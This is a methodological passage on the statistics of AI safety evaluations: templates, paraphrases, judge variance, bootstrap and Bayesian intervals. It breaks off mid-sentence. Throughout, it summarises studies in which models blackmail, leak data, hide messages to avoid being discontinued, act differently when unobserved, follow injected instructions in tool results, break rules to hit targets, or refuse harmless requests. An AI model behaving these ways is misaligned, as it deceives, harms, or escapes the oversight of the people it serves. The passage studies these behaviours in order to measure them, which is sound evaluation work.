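Changing the whole set of scenarios can change a failure rate much more than rerunning the same ones. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it express harmful views on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, highlighted eight questions that they had chosen after seeing the answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that 20% of answers to those eight questions were misaligned, compared with only 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. Sampling more answers to the eight questions would have made the 20% estimate more precise, but would not have shown that the rate was lower on the 48.

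The replication used 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories and sampled three completions of each, for a total of 720. Training GPT-4o on insecure code raised misalignment by 13.4 points on this set, 19.5 points on a test of truthfulness and 23.1 points on a test of deception. These tests aren't agentic, because the model only writes text and has no tools, but they are still relevant to scenario choice. Misalignment rose on every benchmark, by an amount that depended on what the researchers asked.

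Results differ even more between agentic safety benchmarks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four of these benchmarks on up to 22 models. AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks, and InjecAgent hides hostile instructions in the results of the agent's tool calls. Llama-3.1-8B had a harm score of 11% on AgentHarm, but 68% of the InjecAgent attacks on it succeeded (counting only valid outputs). Mistral-Large had 76% on AgentHarm and 19% on InjecAgent, so the order of the two models reverses between the benchmarks.

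Part of this difference comes from the scoring. AgentHarm's harm score measures how much of the harmful task the agent completes, so an agent too weak to finish the task looks safe.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often models avoided blackmail or leaking in 100 decisions set in fictional scenarios. If those decisions came from two templates with 50 trials each, and the correlation within each template were 0.226 as in the invented test, they would provide about as much information as eight independent trials. If each behaviour had only one template, it would also be impossible to tell whether a difference in rates came from the behaviours or from the scenarios.

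Definitions of failure can create differences between scenarios too. The joint exercise that Seah and colleagues describe had 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks of sensitive information, mostly adapted from public benchmarks. Refusing a user's request counts as a pass if the request is openly harmful, but as a failure if the request is harmless and a file contains hostile instructions. A model that refused everything would therefore fail 0% of the first kind of task and 100% of the second, producing a large variance between scenarios even though it always did the same thing. Evaluators can avoid this by recording refusals and harmful actions separately before they estimate variance.

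### When judges matter more than scenarios

The main published counter-example is Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests to chatbots. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and differences between items only 20.8%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that an evaluator should add judges before writing more scenarios.

However, the study varied only the judging. Messing changed the judge model, the wording of its instructions and the temperature, and repeated the judgments. Each of the 141 items was a single stored answer that one of four chatbots had given to a prompt. The analysis therefore doesn't measure run-to-run variation in the chatbots' behaviour, and the differences between items combine the effects of the prompt, the chatbot and chance variation in a single answer. The test also wasn't agentic.

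The percentages are shares of the variance of an average over 141 items and three judges. Multiplying each share by the number of items or judges gives its relative size in a single rating, which is 20.8 × 141 ≈ 2,930 for items and 43.8 × 3 ≈ 131 for judges. In a single rating, the variance between items is therefore about 22 times the variance from judges' overall strictness. Judges contribute more than items to the variance of the average because the study had only three judges.

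The same arithmetic shows what would happen with eight items and the same three judges. Ignoring the smallest terms, the shares would become:

| Source of variance | 141 items (as published) | 8 items (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between items | 20.8% | 51% |
| Judges disagreeing over particular items | 16.7% | 41% |
| Judges' overall strictness | 43.8% | 6% |
| Judges' responses to the wording of instructions | 12.4% | 2% |

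The published column adds up to less than 100% because of the smaller terms. The two largest sources with eight items both shrink as the evaluator adds items. More judges would reduce the second source and the two small ones, but not the first. The calculation is rough because items that share a prompt aren't fully independent.

Even so, Messing's result is a reason for caution with large tests. Once a benchmark has well over a hundred scenarios and only one or two judges, another scenario adds little, and an unusually strict judge shifts the whole result. This problem largely disappears when a program can check what the agent did, as in the office tests, or when there is an answer key, as for MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Messing needed no judge for MMLU, and differences between questions were by far the largest source of variance.

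Which sources of error count also depends on the intended claim. Messing's intervals allow for judges other than the three in the study. If a claim is only about those three, their strictness adds no error. Likewise, scenarios are no longer the main limit on precision if the claim covers only the scenarios in the test.

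## What changes when a scenario is reworded or its details altered

Evaluators who want more trials without writing more scenarios usually reword or adjust the ones they have. In the invented test, variants have a variance component of 0.010, half the 0.020 for templates. Paraphrases change the wording but not the names or details, so they capture only part of that 0.010.

### A thousand paraphrases of one template

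Suppose the evaluators had written one template instead of eight, paraphrased it 1,000 times and run each paraphrase once. Suppose also that the paraphrases differ as much as the invented test's variants do. As an estimate for the whole universe of scenarios, the overall failure rate would then have a variance of

$$\frac{0.020}{1}+\frac{0.010}{1000}+\frac{0.060}{1000}=0.02007,$$

which is a standard error of 14.2 percentage points. More paraphrases shrink the second and third terms but leave the first one alone. Ten paraphrases would already have given 16.4 points, so the other 990 remove about two. Five single trials on five different templates would do better than the thousand, with a standard error of 13.4 points.

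The result of the thousand trials would also look convincing. If the one template were template 8, the evaluators would see about 400 failures and could report 40% ± 3 points, but none of the other seven templates has a failure rate close to that interval. The evaluators couldn't detect this from their data, because a single template leaves no degrees of freedom for estimating the variance between templates. They couldn't use the variance between paraphrases instead, because a model may react the same way to every wording of a blackmail scenario and quite differently to a scenario about payroll.

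Paraphrasing a template protects against a smaller error, the chance that its only wording is unusual. If each of the eight templates had only one variant, run 250 times, the standard error would be 6.1 points instead of 5.1.

### What makes a paraphrase admissible

Messing requires all wordings of a prompt to measure the same construct, meaning the same underlying behaviour or ability. The wordings must share the task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. An agentic scenario has more to keep constant because it also contains facts about the model's situation and reasons for it to misbehave or hold back.

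A single sentence can establish that a human is overseeing the model. In one of the environments that Järviniemi and colleagues built, the sign of oversight is a user's remark that she will check the emails once the model has sent them. Someone editing the prompt could easily cut that remark as padding. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents respond to changes in risk, suggests what the cut might do. Agents behaved safely in 86 original cases that also had a version without oversight. In that version, they became unsafe in 45 of the 86 (52%). Changing the scale of the possible harm made safe agents unsafe in only 14 of 78 cases (18%).

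Rewording a scenario can just as easily change the agent's incentives by accident. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which breaking the rules would improve a performance figure, each in two versions with identical files, tools and rules. In one version the user says that the agent must reach the target, and in the other the user only makes clear how much depends on it. The model gpt-oss-120b misbehaved in 45% of runs when told to reach the target and in 27.5% otherwise. The corresponding rates were 69% and 56% for Grok 4.20, and 42.5% and 45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates rest on about one run per scenario, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The researchers intended the contrast and report the versions separately. An evaluator who mixed such versions by accident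 would wrongly attribute the effect of a changed incentive to wording.

For exam-style questions, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change if it preserves the correct answer and all the information needed to find it. A model checked samples of every kind of change, and three experts labelled the kinds most likely to distort the meaning. All crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases.

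A safety scenario has no correct answer to compare, so researchers use rougher checks of whether a rewording keeps the meaning. To study needless refusals, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, used about 10,000 prompts made up of harmless requests and their paraphrases. They accepted a paraphrase only if a neural network's representation of it had a similarity of at least 0.60 to that of the original. A threshold like that would probably let through a change from "I will check these" to "nobody will check these", since both sentences are about the same thing. A better safeguard is to have a judge rate whether each rewording keeps the intent, then recompute the result without the doubtful ones. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, and their findings barely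 changed.

Even careful authors produce many bad variants. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that are easy for people and made four variants of each. They audited 251 of these question families and discarded 115 because the original or at least two variants were ambiguous, had a wrong reference answer, caused grading problems or strayed from the original task.

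Reviewers of a safety template need to check that a paraphrase gives the model the same facts, incentives, and oversight, and that the judge's instructions still identify the same act. A rewording that changes any of these may still be worth running, but as a separate condition.

### Twelve details varied independently

Järviniemi and colleagues changed such details to learn how far misbehaviour depends on strategic features of a situation, meaning those that affect whether misbehaving would serve a model's goals. They preregistered their analysis plan and varied six strategic factors and six others.

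| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour |
| Whether that goal conflicts with what people want | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| Whether someone threatens to replace or restrict it | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant content |
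| Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | Date on which the scenario is set |
| Whether its reasoning is private | Name of the tag around its reasoning |

Code drew each factor's value independently, so one factor's effect could not be confused with another's. Dates and tags each had eight equally likely values. The researchers weighted the other draws towards values they expected to cause trouble. For example, 75% of trials had a goal conflict. A few factors didn't fit every environment.

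They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression. If *p* is the chance that model *M* misbehaves in environment *E*, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b_{M,E}+c_1(F_1)+\dots+c_{12}(F_{12}).$$

The term *b* is a baseline for that model in that environment, and each *c* is the amount a factor's value adds to the log-odds. Raising *e* to the difference between two values of *c* gives an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 would raise a failure rate from 10% to 18%, or from 1% to 2%.

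The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misbehaviour and instructions about independence. To compare strategic with non-strategic factors, the researchers measured how much the strategic factors improved the regression's predictions, both on their own and when added to the non-strategic ones. They then divided the average of these two improvements by the improvement from all twelve factors. The strategic share was slightly above half, and for most models it was between 30% and 70%. This comparison covers 17 of the 23 models because the data on the other six were inconclusive.

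The non-strategic group includes direct instructions not to misbehave, which are not trivial, so the results don't show that trivial details matter as much as incentives. The tag names had very small effects, only a couple of which were clearly different from zero. Neither the tag nor the date shifted behaviour in a consistent direction.

Besides the twelve shared factors, the researchers also varied some details specific to one environment, which comes close to a paraphrase test. Rewording the user's instructions had almost no effect on misbehaviour. Changing the instructions on when to escalate an incident had a large effect, and so did making a security alert sound theatrical. This is good evidence that wording matters little in agentic scenarios when the facts and incentives stay the same, though it comes from a few environments that the researchers had tuned until models misbehaved.

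Details that nobody thought to list can also matter. In one environment, the model reviews records of other runs for cheating, and a random seed decides which records it sees. The twelve factors predicted gpt-oss-120b's behaviour there poorly, and the researchers believe the choice of records was the reason.

### The same detail in different environments

The goal-conflict effect was especially large in recent Claude models, and much of it came from a single environment, in which a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification, which counted as a failure. When the researchers repeated the analysis without this environment and three others in which it was debatable whether the behaviour was misconduct, the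 effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

Varying a factor within every environment cancels differences between environments in baseline rates, but not in how strongly models respond to the factor. The 628,653 trials are therefore strong evidence about the effect of a goal conflict in these 11 environments, but much weaker evidence about its effect in other environments.

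Claude Haiku 4.5's baseline failure rate also varied across the 11 environments, from 0% to 89%, with a standard deviation of about 30 points. Three of the environments put the model in the company email setting of the 2025 blackmail study, and another three have it choose which messages a chief executive sees.

| Environment | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
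|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company email: alert | 89% | 78% | 92% | 51% |
| Company email: leak of intellectual property | 0% | 36% | 89% | 44% |
| Company email: leak to a supposed justice official | 0% | 2% | 77% | 6% |
| Hiding a message in favour of discontinuing the AI | 3% | 22% | 25% | 2% |
| Hiding a message against improving the AI | 4% | 23% | 21% | 2% |
| Hiding a message against expanding its use | 3% | 22% | 20% | 1% |

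The three message environments behave almost like paraphrases of one template, although their stakes for the model differ. The three email environments share a setting but offer the model different ways to misbehave, and its rates of misbehavior often differ widely between them. An evaluator can't tell from a shared setting alone whether two scenarios count as one template or two.

When pooling environments, Järviniemi and colleagues gave each of *n* environments built from the same base scenario a weight of 1/√*n*. Three related environments therefore get about 0.58 each and together count as about 1.7 environments. This is a compromise between full weights, which would treat them as unrelated, and weights of 1/*n*, which would treat them as copies.

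If *n* related environments estimate the same effect and their estimates have a correlation of ρ′, the most precise average gives each a weight of 1/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ′]. For three environments, this equals the compromise weight of 1/√3 when ρ′ is about 0.37. Judging by the failure rates, that correlation is too low for the message environments. The researchers call the weighting "somewhat unprincipled". They would have preferred a model that treats a factor's effect in each environment as a random draw around its typical effect, but it would have needed many more environments to give precise answers.

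### Typos, formats and variants in ordinary benchmarks

Most research on wording uses exam questions. According to Messing, Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that formatting choices alone could make accuracy vary across a range of 76 percentage points. The same year, Mizrahi and colleagues argued for testing models on many prompts and reporting the distribution of scores.

Romanou and colleagues extended this work to newer models. They applied four kinds of change to eight benchmarks: typos and other damage to words, padding with stray characters, added context, and paraphrases written by GPT-4o. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores by an average of 6.5 points, and the worst paraphrase lowered them by 0.4. For GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points. Paraphrases had little effect on the open-weight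 models, while padding lowered the smallest Llama model's score by 21.6 points. The researchers suggest that paraphrasing by a language model may even make questions easier, because it standardizes the language.

Their main finding is that such changes account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. They describe this estimate as an upper bound because they ran each version of a question only once, so random variation between runs counts as an effect of the changes. The true share can be much lower. If the invented test had only one run per variant, the same calculation would attribute (0.010 + 0.060)/0.090 ≈ 78% of the variance to variants, when their real share is 11%.

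Kelly and colleagues ran every question in the final version of their benchmark six times. That version has 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but the chance of getting all 16 tries right, with four tries at each question in a family, averaged only 85.8%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, because 16 tries give a model more chances to make an error than one try does. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 tries right only 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must have been concentrated on a few questions. A low score on this measure is therefore not by itself evidence that a model is sensitive to wording.

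For each of the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistakes had them on only one of the four variants. The intraclass correlation within families was only 0.09 to 0.20. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three together produced 11.

Here variants differ more than families do, the reverse of the invented test. But these variants go beyond paraphrase, since they can rename things, rearrange a picture or even change the answer. The researchers also kept a variant only if at least one model had failed it during development, which favours variants with some difficulty peculiar to them. The result still matters for safety evaluators who fill templates with new names and details, because a supposedly minor alteration can be what makes a scenario hard.

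### Rewording requests that a model should refuse

Zhou and colleagues gave five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 370 harmful requests in five forms each. The forms were the original, an English paraphrase made by translating the original into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. On average across the models, 12.4% of the original requests and 11.1% of the paraphrases got a harmful answer. The rates for the other three forms ranged from 8% to 12.5%.

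Results for individual requests were much less stable than these averages. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the 370 requests got a safe answer in their original form and an unsafe answer in at least one other form. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a harmful answer to 14.9% of the requests in their original form and to 27.8% in at least one form. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers ran the originals five times at temperature zero on two of the models. The text of the answers often changed, but no request switched from a safe answer to an unsafe one.

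The rewordings made some requests more dangerous and others less so, and across 370 requests these changes nearly cancelled out. With eight templates, they would cancel out much less. The effects also went in both directions on harmless requests. The models answered 6% to 18% of these in their original form but refused them in another.

Wording can have a far larger effect on refusals. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked models to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other services. The models never refused requests for a list, but for doctors and nursing homes they refused 64% to 84% of the time when the wording was about advice or trust. It is doubtful that these wordings are paraphrases, since asking whom to trust with one's health is a weightier question than asking for some names.

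Agents take many steps, so the effect of a difference in wording has more time to grow. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, tested ten mostly small models on mathematics and on questions that draw on several documents. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than reordering, reformatting or adding an irrelevant sentence did. Without the Qwen models, the gap fell to 11.1 points. In an eleventh model, which they examined more closely, the first action usually stayed the same and the reasoning diverged from the second step onwards. A very small model wrote the paraphrases and a slightly larger one checked them, so some paraphrases may have changed the meaning of the question. None of the tasks concerned safety.

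### Why the findings range from negligible to large

Estimates of how much prompt changes matter can differ widely on the same benchmark. Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to changes in the prompt, while Messing attributes 2.7% to wording. Messing compared four ordinary wordings, with no typos or stray characters, and average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. Messing's figure is also a share of the variance of the average score, whereas Romanou and colleagues' figure is a share of the variance of single answers. A rewording that helps on some questions and hurts on others adds a lot to the variance of single answers but very little to the variance of an average over many questions.

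Studies also count different things. A drop in accuracy is a net figure, so newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. Zhang and Guo counted every changed answer, which is partly why paraphrases look harmful in their data and mild in *Brittlebench*. The share of requests that are unsafe in at least one wording can rise but not fall as researchers add wordings, so it isn't comparable between a study with five wordings and one with fifty.

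*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) links stability to how well a model does the task, and reports only minor effects from changes such as replacing spaces with tabs. One possible explanation is that the same shift in log-odds changes a failure rate near 50% much more than one near 1%. Wording should therefore matter most for templates where the model's failure rate is near 50%. Rerunning one wording at temperature zero is a poor way to find such templates, because the requests that Zhou and colleagues reran always got the same verdict, including those that a rewording could turn from safe to unsafe.

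## Confidence intervals from five to twenty templates

The eight template rates in the invented test average 10%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. To build an interval from these figures, the evaluators must choose how many standard errors to extend it on each side, and whether the two sides should be equally long. The usual check is coverage, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval that contains the true value only 85% of the time is too narrow.

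### A t interval across templates

The simplest method reduces each template to one number, its failure rate, and treats the eight rates as the data. It doesn't matter that trials on the same template are correlated, because only their average enters the calculation. With *k* templates, an average rate of *x̄* and a standard deviation *s* between template rates, the interval is

$$\bar x \pm t_{k-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} = 10 \pm 2.365\times\frac{14.3}{\sqrt 8}\approx 10\pm 12 \text{ points.}$$

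The multiplier is 2.365 instead of 1.96 because the evaluators estimated the standard error from the same eight rates, and such an estimate is sometimes much too small. Student's t distribution allows for this, with a multiplier of 2.78 for five templates, 2.26 for ten and 2.09 for twenty.

The interval runs from −2% to 22%, although a failure rate can't be negative. The formula extends the interval equally far on both sides of the average because it assumes that averages of eight rates vary symmetrically around the true rate. But the rates in the invented test have a long upper tail, and eight are too few for averaging to remove the skew. Cutting the interval off at zero is harmless, since no true rate lies below zero. The upper limit is more worrying because it is probably too low.

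Without template 8, for example, the interval would run only from −2% to 13%. A test that happens to omit the worst scenarios gets both a low average and a small standard error, so an interval that misses the true average is usually too low. In a safety test, that is more dangerous than an interval that is too high.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, describe another method, which Miller proposed for model evaluations in 2024. It starts from the usual standard error for independent trials and adds the products of deviations for every pair of trials that share a template:

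$$SE^2 = SE_{\text{indep}}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_t\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(y_{it}-\bar y)(y_{jt}-\bar y)$$

Here *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, *i* and *j* are two trials on template *t*, and *n* is the number of trials. In the invented test, a pair of failures on the same template adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the sum, and a pair with one failure and one pass subtracts 0.09. Failures that cluster in a few templates therefore raise the standard error. The formula doesn't require a model of the correlation and works with unequal numbers of trials per template.

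For the invented test, the formula gives a standard error of 4.7 points, slightly less than the 5.0 from the spread of the template rates. It uses deviations from the sample average, which is calculated from the same eight rates, so the squared deviations are on average only 7/8 of what they should be. Evaluators who then multiply by 1.96 instead of 2.365 make the interval narrower still. The result, 10% ± 9 points, is about three quarters as wide as the t interval and stays above zero only because it is too narrow.

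The next table gives the coverage of this uncorrected interval, assuming that template rates are normally distributed and every template has the same number of trials.

| Templates | Correct multiplier | Coverage of the uncorrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 85% |
| 8 | 2.36 | 89% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 90% |
| 12 | 2.20 | 91% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 93% |

Small-sample corrections address both errors. One of them, CR2, enlarges the deviations and uses a t multiplier with the new standard error. In a balanced test, it multiplies the squared standard error by *k*/(*k* − 1), here 8/7, and reproduces 10% ± 12 points exactly. An evaluator who runs the same number of trials for each template can therefore skip the cluster-robust formula.

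The correction is more useful when the templates have unequal numbers of trials. With 50 trials on four templates and 450 on the other four, the templates with more trials would dominate, and the appropriate multiplier would be closer to 3.18, the value for four templates, than to 2.36, the value for eight.

Bowyer and colleagues tested normal-based intervals on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 independent questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When the simulated questions came in clusters, neither the ordinary interval nor the clustered one had the right coverage in small evaluations. Their title advises against such methods below "a few hundred datapoints", though they deny that any fixed threshold exists. For safety tests, that advice applies to the number of templates, so the invented test would count as very small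 despite its 2,000 trials.

### Resampling whole templates

A cluster bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a formula. It draws eight templates at random, with replacement, from the eight in the test and averages their rates. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. For the invented test, it runs from about 2% to 20%.

Unlike the t interval, this interval is skewed in the right direction and can't go below zero. But it is narrower, for much the same reason that the uncorrected standard error is smaller than the corrected one. The resampled averages vary around the sample average of 10%, and their standard deviation is the same 4.7 points. About a third of the resamples leave out template 8, and none can include a template worse than it.

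Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured coverage on a small language model's real answers to GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates and used the model's score on the whole pool as the true value. Templates explained about three quarters of the variance between variants.

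| Design | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 templates × 2 variants | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates × 5 variants | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates × 10 variants | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

Resampling was much better than ignoring the templates. With 20 templates, the coverage matched the 93% calculated above. With ten, it was lower than the calculated 90%, probably because Qiu's design divided the ten among three difficulty levels, with only three or four in each.

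Qiu found that coverage fell as the number of groups fell. On SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from 12 code repositories, resampling whole repositories gave a coverage of 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository, coverage was zero because every resample is identical, while ignoring the grouping gave 83%. Repositories explained only about 3% of the variance in outcomes, so ignoring them had a limited effect on coverage. Where scenarios explain a third of the variance or more, as in many agentic tests, an evaluator with one or two templates can't get adequate coverage by ignoring the grouping.

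Resampling also fails when most templates produce no failures. If only template 8 had produced any, the overall rate would fall to 5%, and the bootstrap interval would run from 0% to 15%. The upper end would depend on that one template's rate, because 15% is the average of a resample that includes template 8 three times.

In other tests, the same method can give an interval with no width. Suppose one in ten possible templates produces failures half the time and the rest never do, so the true average failure rate is 5%. A test of eight templates has a 43% chance of including none of the bad ones. Every resample then averages zero, so the interval contains only zero and misses the true rate. Coverage therefore can't exceed 57%. With 20 templates, the chance of including no bad ones is still 12%. The t interval also has no width in these cases.

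### The wild cluster bootstrap

Another kind of bootstrap keeps all the templates and flips the signs of their deviations. To test whether the true average could be 5%, for example, the evaluator subtracts 5% from every template rate, then averages these differences again under different patterns of reversed signs. If fewer than 5% of the sign patterns give an average difference at least as far from zero as the observed one, the evaluator rejects 5% as the true average. The interval consists of all the values that this test does not reject.

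Eight templates have 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns, few enough to try them all. For the invented test, the interval runs from exactly 0% to 22.7%. Values below zero are excluded because they make all eight differences positive, and only two of the 256 patterns are then as extreme as the data. At zero, the three templates without failures have a difference of zero, so flipping their signs changes nothing. Sixteen patterns (6.25%) are then as extreme as the data, which is just enough to keep zero in the interval.

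With five templates there are only 32 patterns. The observed pattern and its mirror image are always at least as extreme as the data, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 6.25%. This version therefore needs at least six templates to reject any value at the 5% level. With five, its 95% interval is unbounded.

Flipping signs assumes that template rates lie symmetrically around their average. In the invented test, flipping template 8 around an average of 10% turns its rate of 40% into an impossible −20%. The t interval also relies on symmetry, so the close agreement between the two methods is only weak evidence that skewness isn't a problem.

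### Forty decisions from twelve cases

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop an industrial data analysis when an earlier check shows that the next step would be invalid. Its 97 tasks come from only 15 cases. Experts reviewed 40 decisions, drawn from 12 cases, where the agent should have stopped or changed course. After weighting the sample to match all such decisions, the researchers estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports 47% of the time.

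Resampling whole cases gave an interval of 31–61%. Peng and colleagues then checked this method on simulated data with similar case sizes and rates. Its coverage was 91% with 12 cases and 92% with 15, as the normal calculation predicts. A cluster-robust t interval had better coverage, 93% to 95%, and widened the published interval only slightly, to 30–64%.

Agents acted on invalid evidence in 18 of the 40 decisions. The rate varied by case, from none of three decisions in two cases to all three in another. Without the weights, the corrected cluster-robust standard error is 7.8 points, and the formula for independent decisions gives 7.9. Grouping decisions by case made no visible difference to the standard error because most cases contributed only three or four decisions.

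Grouping the decisions by case mattered far more in the automatically scored results. The 13 agents chose correctly in 19% of 676 decisions to stop or change course. The t interval over the 15 cases is 7% to 31%, or ± 12 points, the same width as in the invented test. Treating the decisions as independent would have given ± 3 points. The 676 decisions give about the same precision as 49 independent ones.

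### Mixed logistic models

The methods so far use only the spread of the observed rates. A mixed logistic model adds an assumption about the shape of their distribution. It sets the log-odds of failure on template *t* to

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\beta+u_t,$$

where β is the log-odds for a central template and the template effects *u* follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. A template without failures causes no infinities, because the fit uses the probability of observing no failures at each possible rate.

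Fitting this model to the invented test by maximum likelihood, leaving out the differences between variants, gives a central rate of about 1.5% and a τ of about 3. The implied average over all templates is about 11%, with an interval from roughly 3% to 35%. (Software usually prints an interval for β, not for this average.)

The upper end is much higher than the t interval's 22%. Three templates had no failures while another had a rate of 40%, and a normal curve in log-odds has to be very wide to fit both. The fitted curve implies that about one template in twelve fails more than half the time, though none of the eight did. That could be true, but it depends mostly on the assumption that the curve is normal.

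Keller and colleagues found the opposite on ordinary benchmarks when they fitted mixed models to the answers of 22 language models on three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, the estimates were close to those from averaging by question, and the intervals were narrower. NIST notes that the narrower intervals require more assumptions, though the fitted model can also be used to check them. A benchmark with many questions has enough data for such checks, but we can't tell from eight templates, three of them at zero, whether a normal curve is the right shape.

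The fitted model also explains why two tests with the same average can differ in precision. The language models scored roughly 83% on both the simple-table questions and the logical-fallacy questions in BIG-Bench Hard. Their results varied more from question to question on the tables, and more between attempts at the same question on the fallacies.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

The Bayesian version of such a model gives a credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and the priors are right. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends this approach for evaluations with little data. Its models pull the estimates for individual tasks or groups towards a common average, more strongly for groups with few trials.

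Luettgau and colleagues fitted binomial and beta-binomial models to GAIA results, with ten attempts at each task. On most tasks, an AI model either succeeded every time or failed every time. The beta-binomial model fitted these results better, and the researchers recommend it for agentic evaluations.

A simple beta-binomial model shows how much the prior on the spread matters with eight templates. The template rates have a mean θ and a concentration *d*, and the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + *d*), so a small *d* means templates differ greatly. The table applies this model to the invented test with a uniform prior on θ and three choices for *d*. One is an exponential prior with mean 1, which Bowyer and colleagues use for clustered questions. Another is an exponential prior with mean 10, which the GAIA model in *HiBayES* uses for its concentration. The third, in the bottom row, fixes *d*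 at 49, as if the evaluator were certain that templates hardly differ.

| Prior on the concentration | Intraclass correlation expected beforehand (median) | Median estimate of the failure rate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.59 | about 15% | 5–39% |
| Exponential, mean 10 | 0.13 | about 10% | 4–30% |
| Fixed at 49 | 0.02 | about 4.5% | 2–7% |

Every row uses the same eight templates. The prior with mean 1 gives a wide interval because it makes large differences between templates likely, so the test could have missed many bad ones. Fixing the correlation at 0.02 gives a narrow interval that excludes the 10% the evaluators observed. This correlation allows for so little difference between templates that three templates with no failures in 750 trials sharply lower the estimate. Few people would fix the correlation like this, but a tight enough prior would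 have much the same effect.

Some of the priors in *HiBayES* would be too tight for a safety test. In the GAIA model, the prior on the spread between tasks has 95% of its probability below about 1 unit of log-odds, but the logistic fit to the invented test gave about 3. In the examples with ordinary benchmarks, the corresponding limit for differences between domains is about 0.2. If the central rate were 10%, a standard deviation of 0.2 would put most templates between 8% and 12%. The prior on the overall average places 95% of its probability between 12% and 88%, which is sensible for exam scores but not for rare misbehaviour. Luettgau and colleagues advise simulating results from the priors before fitting the model, which would reveal all three problems.

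In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a clustered beta-binomial model was the only method with the right coverage at every size. This is strong evidence for the method, but the conditions were favourable because they generated the data from the same distributions that the analysis used as priors. When they varied the true distribution of average rates but kept the uniform prior, the model's coverage was generally still at least as good as that of normal-based intervals.

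### Taking the spread from earlier tests

Evaluators with few templates can estimate the spread from other data. Qiu multiplied the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect, using an intraclass correlation from questions that were not in the test. With ten templates, this raised coverage on GSM-Symbolic from 54% to 93%, better than resampling the ten templates. A pilot with only six other questions gave 90% coverage. On SWE-bench Verified, published results from three earlier systems gave 94%.

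If earlier safety tests had given a correlation of 0.3, the interval for the invented test would be 10% ± 11 points. With 0.2, it would be ± 9 points. The width no longer depends on whether the evaluators happened to include template 8, though the 10% estimate still does.

The method fails if the borrowed correlation is wrong, and Qiu warns that neither experiment justifies using one model's value to plan another's test. The correction also worked poorly for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. With ten templates, its coverage was only 76%. A safety test that asks whether the model misbehaves at least once in 16 runs uses the same kind of score, so the correction may not carry over to it.

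None of these intervals accounts for variation from the choice of judge. In Messing's simulations, intervals that left out variation from judges and the wording of their instructions had lower coverage as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around an average that still contained the judges' error. When the claim concerned only the judges used, intervals that included these components were wider than necessary, with coverage of 99% to 100%.

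### Predicting the rate on a new template

An interval for the average doesn't describe what will happen in any particular situation. A company about to use the model for payroll may care more about the failure rate on one new template. A prediction interval for that rate must include the spread between templates as well as the uncertainty about their average:

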